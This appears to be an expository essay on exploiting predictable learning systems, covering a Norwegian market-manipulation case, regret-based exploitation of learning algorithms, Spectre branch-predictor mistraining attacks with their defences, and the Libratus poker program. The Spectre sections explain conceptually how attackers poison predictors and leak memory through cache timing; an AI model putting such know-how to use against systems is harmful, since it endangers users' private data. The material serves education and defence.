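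The disagreement was about an unwritten exception that lets Norwegian courts acquit somebody whose conduct fits the words of a law if the legislature cannot have meant to punish it. Judge Webster gave the example of an investor who splits a large order into small ones so that the price doesn't rise. He misleads the market about how much he wants to buy, but nobody prosecutes him. She added that some ordinary trading consists of predicting how other people will act and adapting to it, and that what the day traders did was similar. According to the English summary from the Supreme Court of Norway (2012), the day traders "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market". They had traded openly, the experts said that such behaviour was accepted in the market, and the price had recovered after each sequence.

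She also argued that a firm may sensibly choose a program that some people can exploit, because a better one might cost more than it saves. If so, occasional losses are part of the firm's cost of automation, and she was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern the firm itself had programmed.

Tønder and one colleague thought the traders' only purpose was to profit from a price they had made artificial themselves. If the traders wanted credit for exposing a flaw, they could have reported it to the financial regulator, but they used it until they were caught. He also doubted that Timber Hill was the only party affected. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's products.

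The acquittal does not give traders a general licence to exploit predictable algorithms. Webster wrote that she had reached her conclusion with doubt, and she gave weight to the two men being small traders who could do the market little harm. Larsen's lawyer was pleased with the result but disappointed that the court had not clarified the rules on manipulation. The dissent also has a point about repetition. Webster's argument is strongest when a firm knows about the weakness and has decided to accept it, and the judgment does not show that Timber Hill knew.

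### Measuring what a learner could have done

A program that tracked its results would presumably have dropped Timber Hill's rule. But the traders' basic plan, to move the program cheaply into a state they could profit from and then take the profit, can also work against learners that keep very good records. The game that Deng and colleagues constructed shows how. It needs four definitions, which the earlier discussion of their results gave only in words.

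Suppose an opponent and a learner play the same game for T rounds. In round t, the opponent plays aₜ and the learner plays bₜ. The learner's payoff is L(a, b) and the opponent's is O(a, b).

Regret compares the learner's total with that of the best single action:

regret = max over b of Σ L(aₜ, b) − Σ L(aₜ, bₜ)

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

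Swap regret allows a finer comparison. Let π be a rule that replaces each action with some action, such as "wherever you played Right, play Mid instead, and leave the rest alone". Then

swap regret = max over π of Σ [L(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − L(aₜ, bₜ)]

Replacing everything with one action is among the permitted rules, so swap regret is never smaller than regret.

"Mean-based" is the formal name for a learner that follows its running totals. Let S(b) be the total that action b would have earned so far if the learner had played it in every round, and let γ be a small number that shrinks towards zero as T grows. The learner is mean-based if, whenever S(b) is more than γT below another action's total, it plays b in the next round with probability at most γ.

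In the same notation, the Stackelberg value is

V = max of O(α, b), over all fixed mixtures α of the opponent's actions and all b that are best replies to α

### A thousand rounds against a learner with a good memory

In the game Deng and colleagues use, the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's. One of the learner's payoffs, a very small number in the original, is 0.1 here.

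| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom with a probability q between 1/11 and 1/2, the best reply is Right, and the opponent averages 4q − 2 a round, which is at most 0. If q is below 1/11, the best reply is Left, and the opponent gets 0. The most the opponent can average by committing to a fixed mixture, called the Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

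The learner now always plays the action with the highest total so far, and plays Left if there is a tie. The opponent plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action | Opponent's winnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 525 | 25 | −475 | 0 | Left | 0 |
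| 551 | −1 | −449 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 398 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 898 |

The opponent gains nothing in the first 500 rounds, but they leave Mid with a total of −500. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes the learner's best action, but the learner's totals don't reflect this for another 500 rounds. The learner plays Left for the first 51 of those rounds and Right for the remaining 449, and the opponent gains 2 each time the learner plays Right.

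The opponent has to know in advance when to stop, because if it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would take the lead and the opponent would start losing 2 a round. It also can't easily repeat the plan. Left now stands at −450 and gains only 0.1 whenever the opponent plays Top, so bringing it back level with Right would take 4,500 rounds, during which the learner would play Right and the opponent would lose 2 each time. The day traders, by contrast, could repeat their sequence dozens of times because the price recovered after each one.

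A learner that always plays the action that has done best so far is also easier to exploit than algorithms designed to guarantee low regret. Hartline's (2026) review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, includes a short proof that every learner without randomness has high regret in the worst case. An opponent who can predict the learner's next action can set the reward for that action to 0 and the reward for every other action to 1.

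Exponential weights is a standard algorithm that avoids this. Each action has a weight that grows by a fixed percentage for every point in its total, and the learner picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. In the game above, it sometimes plays Right while the opponent is still playing Top, and the opponent loses 2. With the learning rate that Hartline gives for three actions and 1,000 rounds, the same plan would earn the opponent about 260 on average instead of 898. But the random choices matter less as the totals grow further apart, and over 100,000 rounds the plan would earn about 0.8 a round. Deng and colleagues' theorem is about this long-run gain and covers every mean-based learner.

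### Keeping a separate record for each action

The learner's problem was that Mid's bad record came from rounds in which the opponent had been playing differently. Hartline explains how a learner with low swap regret avoids this problem. In effect, it keeps a separate set of totals for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it first switches from Left to Right, the set for Right is empty. After one round of Bottom, that set shows −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so the learner switches to Mid. An opponent that kept to its plan would then lose about 900 instead of winning about 900.

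The protection holds in every game of this kind. If the learner has low swap regret, Right must have been close to its best reply to the mixture the opponent played across all the rounds in which the learner played Right. The opponent could therefore have averaged no more than about the Stackelberg value in those rounds, since that is the most it can get when the learner makes a best reply. The same reasoning applies to the rounds in which the learner played Left or Mid.

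In the thousand rounds above, the learner's swap regret was 450. It would have earned 449 more by playing Mid wherever it played Right, and 1 more by playing Right wherever it played Left. In this game the opponent can win at most 2 points above the Stackelberg value for each point of swap regret. The limit here was therefore 900, and the opponent won 898, so its plan gained nearly as much as the learner's regret allowed.

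In other games, the opponent gains more for each unit the learner loses. Hartline gives an example in which the learner's mistake lowers its payoff by a tiny amount, say 0.01 a round, while the opponent gains 1. The guarantee still holds in the limit, but a learner may take a very long time to correct such a small error, and the opponent can profit in the meantime.

A learner with low swap regret also takes longer to learn. The usual way to build one is to run a separate no-regret algorithm for each action and combine their recommendations. With the best version Hartline mentions, a learner with k actions needs about k times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. That delay is tolerable with three actions but could be a problem for a shop choosing among a hundred prices.

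Low swap regret is not always the better choice. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes games in which a player facing a low-swap-regret learner does at least as well with ordinary low regret as with low swap regret, whichever particular algorithms the two sides use. A low-swap-regret learner is the safest from the two-stage plan, but it can be easier to figure out for opponents who don't know its payoffs and have to find their own best fixed mixture of actions by playing. In some games, this takes a manageable number of rounds against any low-swap-regret learner, but against a mean-based learner the number grows exponentially with the size of the game.

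### Where the plan cannot work

Ordinary low regret is enough to protect the learner in any constant-sum game, such as matching pennies, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The learner earns nearly as much as its best single action would have earned against the opponent's overall mix of actions, and that amount is at least the learner's equilibrium payoff. The opponent can therefore earn little more than its own equilibrium payoff.

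Low ordinary regret is also enough if the learner has only two actions. The learner can then swap actions in only three ways: play the first throughout, play the second throughout, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so if both of those are small, the learner has low swap regret without any special design.

Timber Hill's dealings with the two traders were close to constant-sum, since the firm lost what they gained, apart from brokerage fees. So the result about mean-based learners doesn't explain its losses. A program with low regret should have been able to limit them over a few months of trading. It is more likely that Timber Hill's program took no account of its losses at all. These theorems apply only roughly here, because they assume that an action affects payoffs only in its own round, while a trader who buys shares in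 one round still holds them in the next.

### Predictable, but with nothing to regret

A predictable algorithm can still perform well. In *Mean-Based Algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) distinguish regret, which evaluates what an algorithm has already done, from the mean-based property, which describes what it will do next. They show that an algorithm can be mean-based and have low regret, even if it sees only the payoffs of the actions it played.

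The thousand-round game supports them. The learner earned 50 points in the first half of the game and then lost 51 in the 51 rounds before it gave up Left, for a total of −1. Playing either Mid or Right throughout would have earned 0, so its regret was 1 point in 1,000 rounds, which is very low. If the opponent had settled for the Stackelberg value by mixing Top and Bottom equally, the learner's best reply would have been Right, for a payoff of 0, which is about what it actually earned.

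But it could have earned much more, 550, by playing Left in the first half and Mid in the second. An owner who checked only its regret would see nothing wrong, and strictly speaking, the opponent took nothing from the learner. But the opponent played Bottom 500 times in a row and the learner answered with Right 449 times, a pattern that should prompt the owner to investigate and that swap regret detects.

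Durmann and Kleber also prove a limit on how predictable such learners can be. A shop that charges 200 kroner finds out how well 200 kroner sells, but learns nothing directly about 180. It has to keep trying prices that look bad in case they have improved. Durmann and Kleber prove that for learners in this position, γ cannot shrink faster than roughly 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. After 10,000 rounds that is about 1 per cent, up to a constant factor. An opponent therefore can't count on such a learner to avoid every action whose average is only slightly behind, or to stop experimenting altogether.

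### Auctions and price competition

Among commercial settings, researchers have studied the two-stage plan most closely in repeated auctions, such as those for advertising space on search pages. Durmann and Kleber describe a strategy that Braverman and colleagues worked out in 2018 for a seller facing a mean-based bidder. The seller starts with low prices, so that aggressive bidding builds up a high total profit for the bidder. Then the seller raises prices, and the bidder keeps bidding aggressively because of those earlier profits.

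If a click always had the same known value to the bidder, and the bidder could only buy or stay out, the seller would gain nothing by giving clicks away first and charging more later. When each click is worth 1 krone, 500 free rounds followed by 500 rounds at 2 kroner bring in 1,000 kroner. Charging 1 krone throughout brings in the same amount, which is the most a seller can get from a learner with two actions. The seller can gain when the value varies and only the bidder knows it. Suppose a click is worth 1 krone half the time and 2 kroner the other half. A fixed price of 1 krone always sells and a fixed price of 2 kroner sells half the time, so either brings in an average of 1 krone a round. According to Hartline, a seller who manipulates a mean-based bidder can extract the full value of what it sells, which here would be close to 1.5 kroner a round. Ordinary low swap regret doesn't fully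 protect the bidder in games with private information like this one, so the bidder needs a stricter version.

A learner can also gain from being led. When two sellers compete on price, one can commit to a high price, and a learner that responds will settle on a fairly high price too. Both sellers are then better off, while their customers pay more. This is a problem for competition authorities, and Hartline's review discusses whether they could require pricing programs to pass a test of low swap regret.

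The recent evidence from simulated markets is mostly about how fast the learners settle. Durmann and Kleber ran two new mean-based algorithms in a simulated market where sellers compete on price. The new algorithms settled somewhat more slowly than standard no-regret algorithms, but faster and more steadily than earlier mean-based versions. All the sellers were learning at once, so the experiment did not test how much a seller could earn by setting out to exploit the others.

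There is better evidence that real bidders are predictable. Hartline writes that the bids of regular participants in frequent auctions, including those for advertising, often move in cycles and generally look algorithmic. An analyst can use this to estimate what a bidder is trying to maximise, using a method from Nekipelov and colleagues (2015). Suppose a bidder won 60 clicks for 30 kroner, and a higher bid would have won 100 clicks for 70 kroner. If the bidder has no regret about its bid, a click must be worth at most 1 krone to it, since the extra 40 clicks would have cost 40 kroner. If a lower bid would have won 40 clicks for 14 kroner, a click must be worth at least 0.80 kroner. Allowing for some regret widens the range.

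A real adversary may not have to guess the learner's payoffs. A trader on the Oslo exchange could see only prices and volumes, but a company that runs an auction has a record of every bid and can calculate what any other bid would have won. Hartline reports that Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) applied methods of this kind to online advertising auctions and predicted how bidders would respond to changes, such as a change in supply, better than older statistical methods did. An auction company would still have to turn such a forecast into a profitable sequence of prices, and these studies don't show that any company has done so.

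## Branch predictors in computer processors

A branch predictor is the part of a processor that guesses what a program will do next. It learns from every program that runs on the processor, so one program can train it to make a wrong guess that harms another. Timber Hill's program also learned from whoever traded with it, but Timber Hill itself bore the losses.

### Why a processor guesses

A program is a list of instructions, and a branch is an instruction that decides which instruction runs next. At a conditional branch, the program either jumps to another place in the list or continues with the next instruction. For example, it might jump to an error message if a customer's account number is too long. An indirect branch can lead to many places, because the program looks up the destination as it runs.

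The processor often reaches a branch before it has the value that decides the outcome. Fetching that value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018, *Spectre Attacks*). To use that time, the processor saves a copy of its working values, guesses the outcome and carries on, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess was right, it keeps the results. If not, it discards them, restores the saved values and takes the correct path, losing about as much time as if it had waited. On one laptop, the processor could get at least 188 simple instructions past an undecided branch.

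### A counter that learns from wrong guesses

The textbook predictor for conditional branches keeps a two-bit counter, a number from 0 to 3, for each branch. It predicts "no jump" at 0 or 1 and "jump" at 2 or 3. The counter goes up by one when the program jumps at that branch and down by one when it doesn't, but always stays between 0 and 3.

Suppose a program runs a four-iteration loop twice. In each run, the branch at the end of the loop jumps back three times and then lets the program continue. The counter starts at 0.

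| Branch | Counter | Guess | Outcome | Guess was | New counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No jump | Jump | Wrong | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | No jump | Jump | Wrong | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Jump | Jump | Right | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Jump | No jump | Wrong | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Jump | Jump | Right | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | Jump | Jump | Right | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | Jump | Jump | Right | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | Jump | No jump | Wrong | 2 |

From then on, the counter is wrong once per run of the loop, at the exit. The exit lowers it only to 2, so it still predicts "jump" when the loop starts again. A predictor that repeated the last outcome, as the pennies machine did, would also get the first jump of each new run wrong.

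The counter is also easy to train. Three jumps in a row bring it to 3 from any starting value, so whoever controls those three outcomes knows the next guess. If the counter is at 1 and the branch alternates between jumping and not jumping, starting with a jump, the counter moves back and forth between 1 and 2, and every guess is wrong.

Real predictors handle regular patterns by recording recent branches and keeping a separate entry for each history. In the loop above, an exit always follows three jumps in a row, so a predictor that stores the last three outcomes can learn to predict the exit too. Some newer designs also record where each branch came from and where it went. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports that this significantly improves accuracy.

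### How a wrong guess gives away a secret

Processor designers used to regard a wrong guess as only a loss of time, since the processor throws away the results. In January 2018, Kocher and colleagues described a group of attacks they named Spectre, which use wrong guesses to read secrets. A team at Google had independently found some of the same attacks.

Spectre depends on two parts of the processor that programs share, one of which is the branch predictor. Kocher and colleagues found that the predictors they tested did not distinguish between programs and compared only part of each branch's address. An attacker's program can therefore train the predictor by repeating a pattern of branches, and the processor will make the same prediction when the victim's program reaches a branch that the predictor treats as the same. The victim's program then briefly runs instructions that it would not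 otherwise have run at that point.

The other shared part is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. After a wrong guess, the processor restores its working values but leaves the cache as it is. If the discarded instructions loaded data from a memory address that depended on a secret, that data is still in the cache. A program can read it faster than data from main memory, so the attacker can work out the secret by timing such reads.

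Security researchers say the attacker "mistrains" or "poisons" the predictor. In the terms used for the Oslo traders, this is closer to manipulation, because the attacker's program really made the jumps the predictor recorded.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on three generations of Intel processors (Ivy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake), on AMD's Ryzen, and on several ARM-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. Their unoptimized test program read about 10 kilobytes a second on a laptop. They also wrote a script that ran in the Chrome browser and read private memory from its own browser process. The attacks could read data but not change it. They mainly endangered machines on which an attacker could already run code, which include any computer that opens web pages and any cloud server that several customers share. Mistraining did not carry over from one processor to another.

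Researchers name the main variants after the part of the processor that the attacker mistrains.

| Variant | What the processor guesses wrongly |
|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT, or v1 | Whether a conditional branch will jump |
| Spectre-BTB, or v2 | Where an indirect branch will lead |
| Spectre-RSB | Where the program will go when it finishes a subroutine |
| Spectre-STL | Whether a read from memory has to wait for an earlier write |

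Within months of the original paper, *ret2spec* (2018) extended the attacks to the guesses about subroutines. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), researchers have since shown that all four variants work on three commercial processors built to RISC-V, an open standard. The researchers read protected memory from one processor at 338 bytes a second. Different manufacturers' processors share this weakness because they all guess from past behaviour.

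### Barriers and detours

The simplest fix is a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait until the outcome of the branch has been computed. Kocher and colleagues warned that putting one after every conditional branch would severely reduce performance. Protecting only the sensitive parts of a program would not be enough, because an attack can use any other code in the same program. According to Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, the usual defence for conditional branches is still a barrier or code that blanks out dangerous values while the processor is acting on a prediction.

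Most of the later repairs address indirect branches, where the attacker can influence which code the victim runs. The first widely used repair, the retpoline, replaces each indirect branch with a return, the instruction that ends a subroutine. Processors normally guess where a return will go from a separate list of recent calls, and the software can put a harmless destination on that list just beforehand. In *Training Solo*, Wiebing and Giuffrida call the slowdown from retpolines nontrivial and write that newer defences have replaced them.

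The retpoline depended on attackers being unable to influence the guess for a return. In 2022, an attack called Retbleed showed that they could. On Intel processors the list could run out of entries, and on AMD processors other branches could interfere with the guess. Software for Intel machines now refills the list before it runs out. AMD's fix sent every return in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a single protected place.

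This repair in turn depended on processors predicting branches only where the program has them. Researchers found that AMD processors could also predict a branch at an ordinary instruction, and used this in an attack called Inception to fill the list of calls while the kernel was running. AMD then had the kernel put a harmless entry at the top of the list just before every return. Trujillo and Yan, who call this repair saferet, found a way around it in 2026.

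### Separating what different users have taught

Processor makers also started to isolate the predictor's learned state. Newer Intel and AMD processors keep ordinary programs from influencing predictions in the kernel, which can read all of the machine's memory. They also provide a command to reset the predictions for indirect branches when switching from one program to another.

At first, isolation covered the predictor's learned destinations but not the record of recent branches it used to choose among them. In 2022, a technique called branch history injection exploited this gap. An attacker could no longer add a false destination to the kernel's entries, but could arrange a history that made the predictor select the wrong entry. Researchers initially thought the attacker had to load a small program into the Linux kernel, but later work showed that this wasn't necessary.

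Intel's fix for older processors clears the branch history on entry to the kernel, which Wiebing and Giuffrida say adds a nontrivial overhead. Newer processors have a hardware setting to keep the kernel's predictions independent of other programs' histories. When Wiebing and Giuffrida tested it, they found that the predictor stopped using any history, even the kernel's own, for indirect branches in the kernel, which removed part of what had made it accurate.

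According to Cybersecurity Help's *New Spectre bypass impacts Intel and AMD CPUs*, a flaw in several generations of Intel processors also caused the reset command to leave some old predictions for returns in place. An attacker's program could use these predictions to read a password hash, a scrambled form of a password that attackers can try to crack.

### Three ways around isolation in 2025

To isolate users, the processor has to label each prediction with its correct source. *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, showed that Intel processors could mislabel predictions. The outcome of a branch reaches the predictor after a short delay. If the processor switches from a program to the kernel during that delay, the predictor can store what it learned from the program as if it came from the kernel.

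Intel corrected this with an update to the processor's built-in software. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* quotes the researchers' finding that the update reduced performance by up to 2.7 per cent on one family of processors. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that standard benchmark results with the update stayed within the normal variation between runs. Both could be true, since 2.7 per cent was the worst case.

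Even correct labels don't help if the victim itself trains the predictor. Linux lets ordinary programs install small filters in the kernel, for instance to inspect network traffic, and the processor treats the branches in those filters as the kernel's own. Wiebing and Giuffrida used such filters to make the kernel mistrain the predictor for its own branches. On a recent Intel processor they read kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes a second. On two older processors, which had an additional hardware fault, they reached 15 and 17 kilobytes a second and found the administrator's password hash in a minute on average.

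Widely used software such as Docker and Chrome depends on the filters, so forbidding them was not an option. Intel's fixes include a new instruction that acts as a barrier for the branch history, updates for the hardware faults, and a change to where the kernel places its indirect branches.

Two kernel branches can also share a prediction by chance, because the predictor stores only part of each address. On one Intel design, it can distinguish about 4.2 million (2²²) addresses. Wiebing and Giuffrida estimated that a version of the kernel contains 5,811 pairs of branches that an attacker could exploit if they shared a prediction. The chance that at least one of these pairs shares a prediction is about 5,811 / 4.2 million, or 0.14 per cent. Across 1,000 different builds of the kernel, the chance that at least one is exploitable is about 75 per cent, if the builds' chances are independent.

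VMScape, an attack also from 2025, showed that processor makers had built too few boundaries into their branch predictors. Cloud companies run their customers' programs in virtual machines, or guests, on a computer called the host. Openwall (2025), a security project, quotes the researchers as concluding that the predictor on every generation of AMD's Zen processors could not distinguish between host and guest. The host's kernel was protected, but part of the software that runs virtual machines is an ordinary program on the host, without that protection. A guest could influence that program's predictions and read its memory, at 32 bytes a second according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*.

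The repair resets the predictor each time control passes from a guest to that software, which typically reduces performance by about 1 per cent. Some older Intel processors were also vulnerable, and Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) describes the company's work with Linux developers to apply existing defences to them.

### The gap between cleaning and use

These repairs isolate the predictor's state or replace it with harmless entries. Most of them then rely on that state staying uncorrupted until the processor uses it. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan published an attack that breaks this assumption.

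A timer can interrupt the kernel during that gap, and branches in the code that handles the interruption can retrain the predictor. The gap in saferet is only two instructions wide and usually lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack that can slip past Intel*. Trujillo and Yan hit it often enough to read kernel memory on an AMD Zen 2 processor at 5.47 bytes a second, with 92 per cent accuracy. They made ten attempts to locate the file with the administrator's password hash, averaging 18 minutes each, and succeeded five times.

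AMD released a patch for Linux. On Intel processors, the researchers caused wrong guesses in the kernel but did not build a complete attack. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) treats the problem as covered by its existing advice and says the company has not seen a complete attack on its processors in the real world.

Cleaning the predictor again after every interruption could stop the attack on AMD's defence. But on older Intel processors, Trujillo and Yan expect that clearing the history again would make the wrong guesses more predictable. The history would be identical after each interruption, so the predictor would use the same bad entry every time.

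Another attack, Branch Target Reuse, followed in September. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that it targets just-in-time compilers, which browsers and other programs use to produce machine code while running. When such a compiler replaces one piece of code with another in the same place, the predictor still holds the destinations it learned from the old code. Defences that act when control passes between users do not prevent this, because the code changes without such a switch. Root.cz's *Branch Target Reuse, nový útok typu Spectre v2 cílící na JIT kompilátory* adds that no current processor updates its predictor to match changes in the code.

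Reports differ on how fast the attack leaks data. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives expected rates of 5.4 and 5.7 kilobytes a second on two Intel designs, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes a second. The researchers built two exploits, which may explain some of the difference. Linux now resets the predictor when it reuses memory for just-in-time compiled code. Oracle chose to randomise where its compiler puts code, and Mozilla relies on keeping websites in separate processes, partly because resets would slow the browser.

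### An error that the predictor does not register

A branch predictor gets much better feedback than a spam filter. The processor checks every prediction, usually within nanoseconds, and no adversary can falsely report that a branch went the other way. After a Spectre attack, the predictor learns from the victim's branch. Its entry moves towards the correct outcome, so the attacker may have to train it again.

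But the predictor learns only which way the branch went. The counter in the loop example would drop from 3 to 2 whether the discarded instructions had loaded part of a password or nothing of interest. Predictors learn from feedback that measures speed, and a wrong guess that leaks data takes no more time than any other. The victim's program also finishes with the correct results, so its owner sees no error.

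Only people can learn from the leak, and they put what they learn into patches. This takes far longer than the predictor takes to learn. Wiebing and Giuffrida told manufacturers about their findings in March 2024 and published them in 2025. Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel in February 2026, six months before publication.

Greater accuracy would not solve the problem either, because a predictor can be right about almost every branch in ordinary programs and still follow a pattern that an attacker has set up. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* examines two features that designers added to make branch histories more accurate, and shows that both gave attackers new ways to cause wrong predictions across the boundary with the kernel. Similarly, the maximum entropy spam filter was more accurate but easier to defeat.

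### Resetting, isolating or redesigning

Resetting the predictor erases useful lessons along with harmful ones, so the time lost depends on how often the processor resets it. Suppose, for illustration, that a program regularly uses 1,000 branches, relearning each one takes two wrong guesses, and each wrong guess wastes 20 cycles. Each reset then wastes 40,000 cycles, or about 13 microseconds at three billion cycles a second. At 100 resets a second, the processor would lose 0.13 per cent of its time. If it reset the predictor on every call to the kernel, a program making 10,000 calls a second would lose 13 per cent. This difference shows why operating systems use resets when they switch between programs but usually avoid them on entry to the kernel.

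Isolation slows the processor less than clearing the predictor because each side keeps what it has learned, but it has also failed in more ways. Designers have to identify every boundary, isolate every structure that affects a prediction and attach the right label in time, and the attacks described above exploited mistakes in all three tasks. Kaveh Razavi, one of the researchers behind Branch Privilege Injection, told SciTechDaily that the discoveries point to fundamental flaws in the architecture and that "the gaps have to be found one by one and then closed."

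The leak rates were 10 kilobytes a second in 2018, 17 kilobytes a second in 2025 and about 5 bytes a second in August 2026. The targets and defences were different each time, so these figures don't show that attacks have become steadily weaker. Isolation has still been worthwhile, because it stops the original attack on the kernel, in which any program could train the kernel's predictions directly, and the latest repairs have had little measured effect on performance.

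Redesigning the predictor could remove some of these weaknesses. Wiebing and Giuffrida suggest storing more of each address so that fewer branches share a prediction, preventing one type of branch from training predictions for another, and checking the address and the history separately. This would be better than finding and patching individual collisions, but it can't help existing processors. To hide the traces of wrong guesses, Kocher and colleagues considered keeping speculative data out of the cache until the processor had confirmed the guess, but they concluded that the timing of the discarded work could still reveal secrets.

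The most robust defence is for the processor not to act on its guess. When Wiebing and Giuffrida tested AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors with the default isolation switched on, they found that the kernel no longer ran any instructions past an indirect branch until the branch's destination was known. Until then, the processor only fetched the code at the predicted destination. AMD said that its existing defences were sufficient against the researchers' attacks. Waiting gives up possible speed gains for safety, but AMD imposed it only on the kernel. VMScape still worked on both generations because it attacked host software running outside the kernel.

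## Libratus, a poker program that repaired its gaps overnight

A branch predictor learns from whatever code runs on it, so an attacker can train it. Libratus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used its opponents' behaviour mostly to choose which gap in its strategy to work on next, and calculated the repair itself.

In January 2017, Libratus played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. "Heads-up" means two players face each other, and "no-limit" means a player can bet up to all of their chips. Each player gets two private cards, up to five shared cards appear on the table, and there are four rounds of betting. A player wins the pot by having the better hand at the end or by getting the other player to fold.

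After 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus was ahead by $1,766,250 in chips. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind, a compulsory bet, was $100, so this was about $14.70 a hand. The p-value was 0.0002, meaning luck alone would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches. That calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides changed their play during the match, but the margin was very large by the standards of the game.

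### A plan for a simpler game

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for any computer to work through. Brown and Sandholm therefore started with a simplified version, which they call an abstraction. It allows only certain bet sizes, and in the last two rounds it treats similar hands as identical. In the fourth round, it sorts 2.4 billion situations into 1.25 million groups.

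Libratus then played this simpler game against itself. After each simulated hand, the algorithm worked out how much more or less each other possible action would have earned and added that difference to the action's regret. It chose actions with higher regret more often in later hands. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over many hands approaches a Nash equilibrium. The resulting strategy, called the "blueprint", was detailed for the first two rounds and only approximate for the last two. It took about 15 million hours of computing time, according to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017).

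### Solving the rest of the hand during play

From the third betting round at the latest, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. It treated each possible combination of cards separately, and whenever the opponent made a bet that was missing from the abstraction, it solved the rest of the game again with that bet included.

Earlier programs had done this by assuming the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, which an opponent can exploit by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method. In the calculation, the simulated opponent can either play on against the new strategy or take the amount his hand was worth under the blueprint. The algorithm looks for a strategy that gives him no reason to play on, whatever cards he holds. If the blueprint's estimates of those amounts are accurate, the new strategy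 can't be much worse than the best one available for that part of the game.

Brown and Sandholm tested the two methods on smaller poker games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses on average to the worst possible opponent than perfect play would lose. In one game, the blueprint had an exploitability of 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The older method increased this to 397, while the safer one reduced it to 10. (The older method did better in another of the three games, and Libratus still used it once per hand, on first reaching the third round.)

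Solving during play made Libratus stronger. Using only the raw blueprint, it roughly broke even with Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. With the full method of solving during play, it won by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### Three repairs a night

In the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounded an unfamiliar bet to a nearby size in the blueprint. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets 100. If he is bluffing, he wins 100 when the program folds and loses 100 when it calls, so the program can make bluffing unprofitable by calling half the time. Against a bet of 150, calling 40 per cent of the time is enough, because the bluffer is risking more to win the same pot. A program that rounds 150 down to 100 still calls half the time, and loses an extra 15 chips on average whenever the opponent has a strong hand. The blueprint included many bet sizes in these rounds,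 so Libratus's actual errors were smaller.

The self-improver was designed to close such gaps. Each day, it chose three bet sizes that the four professionals had used in the first betting round, giving priority to those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint. Overnight, a supercomputer calculated a strategy for responding to each one. If the calculation had settled well enough by morning, Libratus added the new strategy to the blueprint. Sandholm told Aupperlee that large gaps sometimes took more than one night (*How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*).

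### What the professionals found

The professionals pooled their observations every evening, even though most of the $200,000 prize depended on how well each did compared with the others. The university gave them records of the hands, which they searched for weaknesses in Libratus's play. After six days they were only about $50,000 behind.

They then decided to re-raise every hand with a bet size they thought Libratus handled badly. The plan failed, but this doesn't necessarily show that the self-improver worked, because they seem to have started losing on the first day, before the program could have learned from it overnight. They may have been wrong about the weakness, and Les and Kim said they were also unlucky.

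Chou said in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) that whenever the team found a weakness, "the weakness disappears the next day". Kim told Aupperlee that each supposed hole had either never existed or been patched. The players found it hard to tell which, because they lacked the statistical displays they used online. "Is it folding less? We were never sure," McAulay said.

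They also misunderstood how the program was learning. Some thought it was playing differently against each of them, and others thought it was adapting to their styles during play. They did respond sensibly to its strength in the later rounds by betting more aggressively early in the hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

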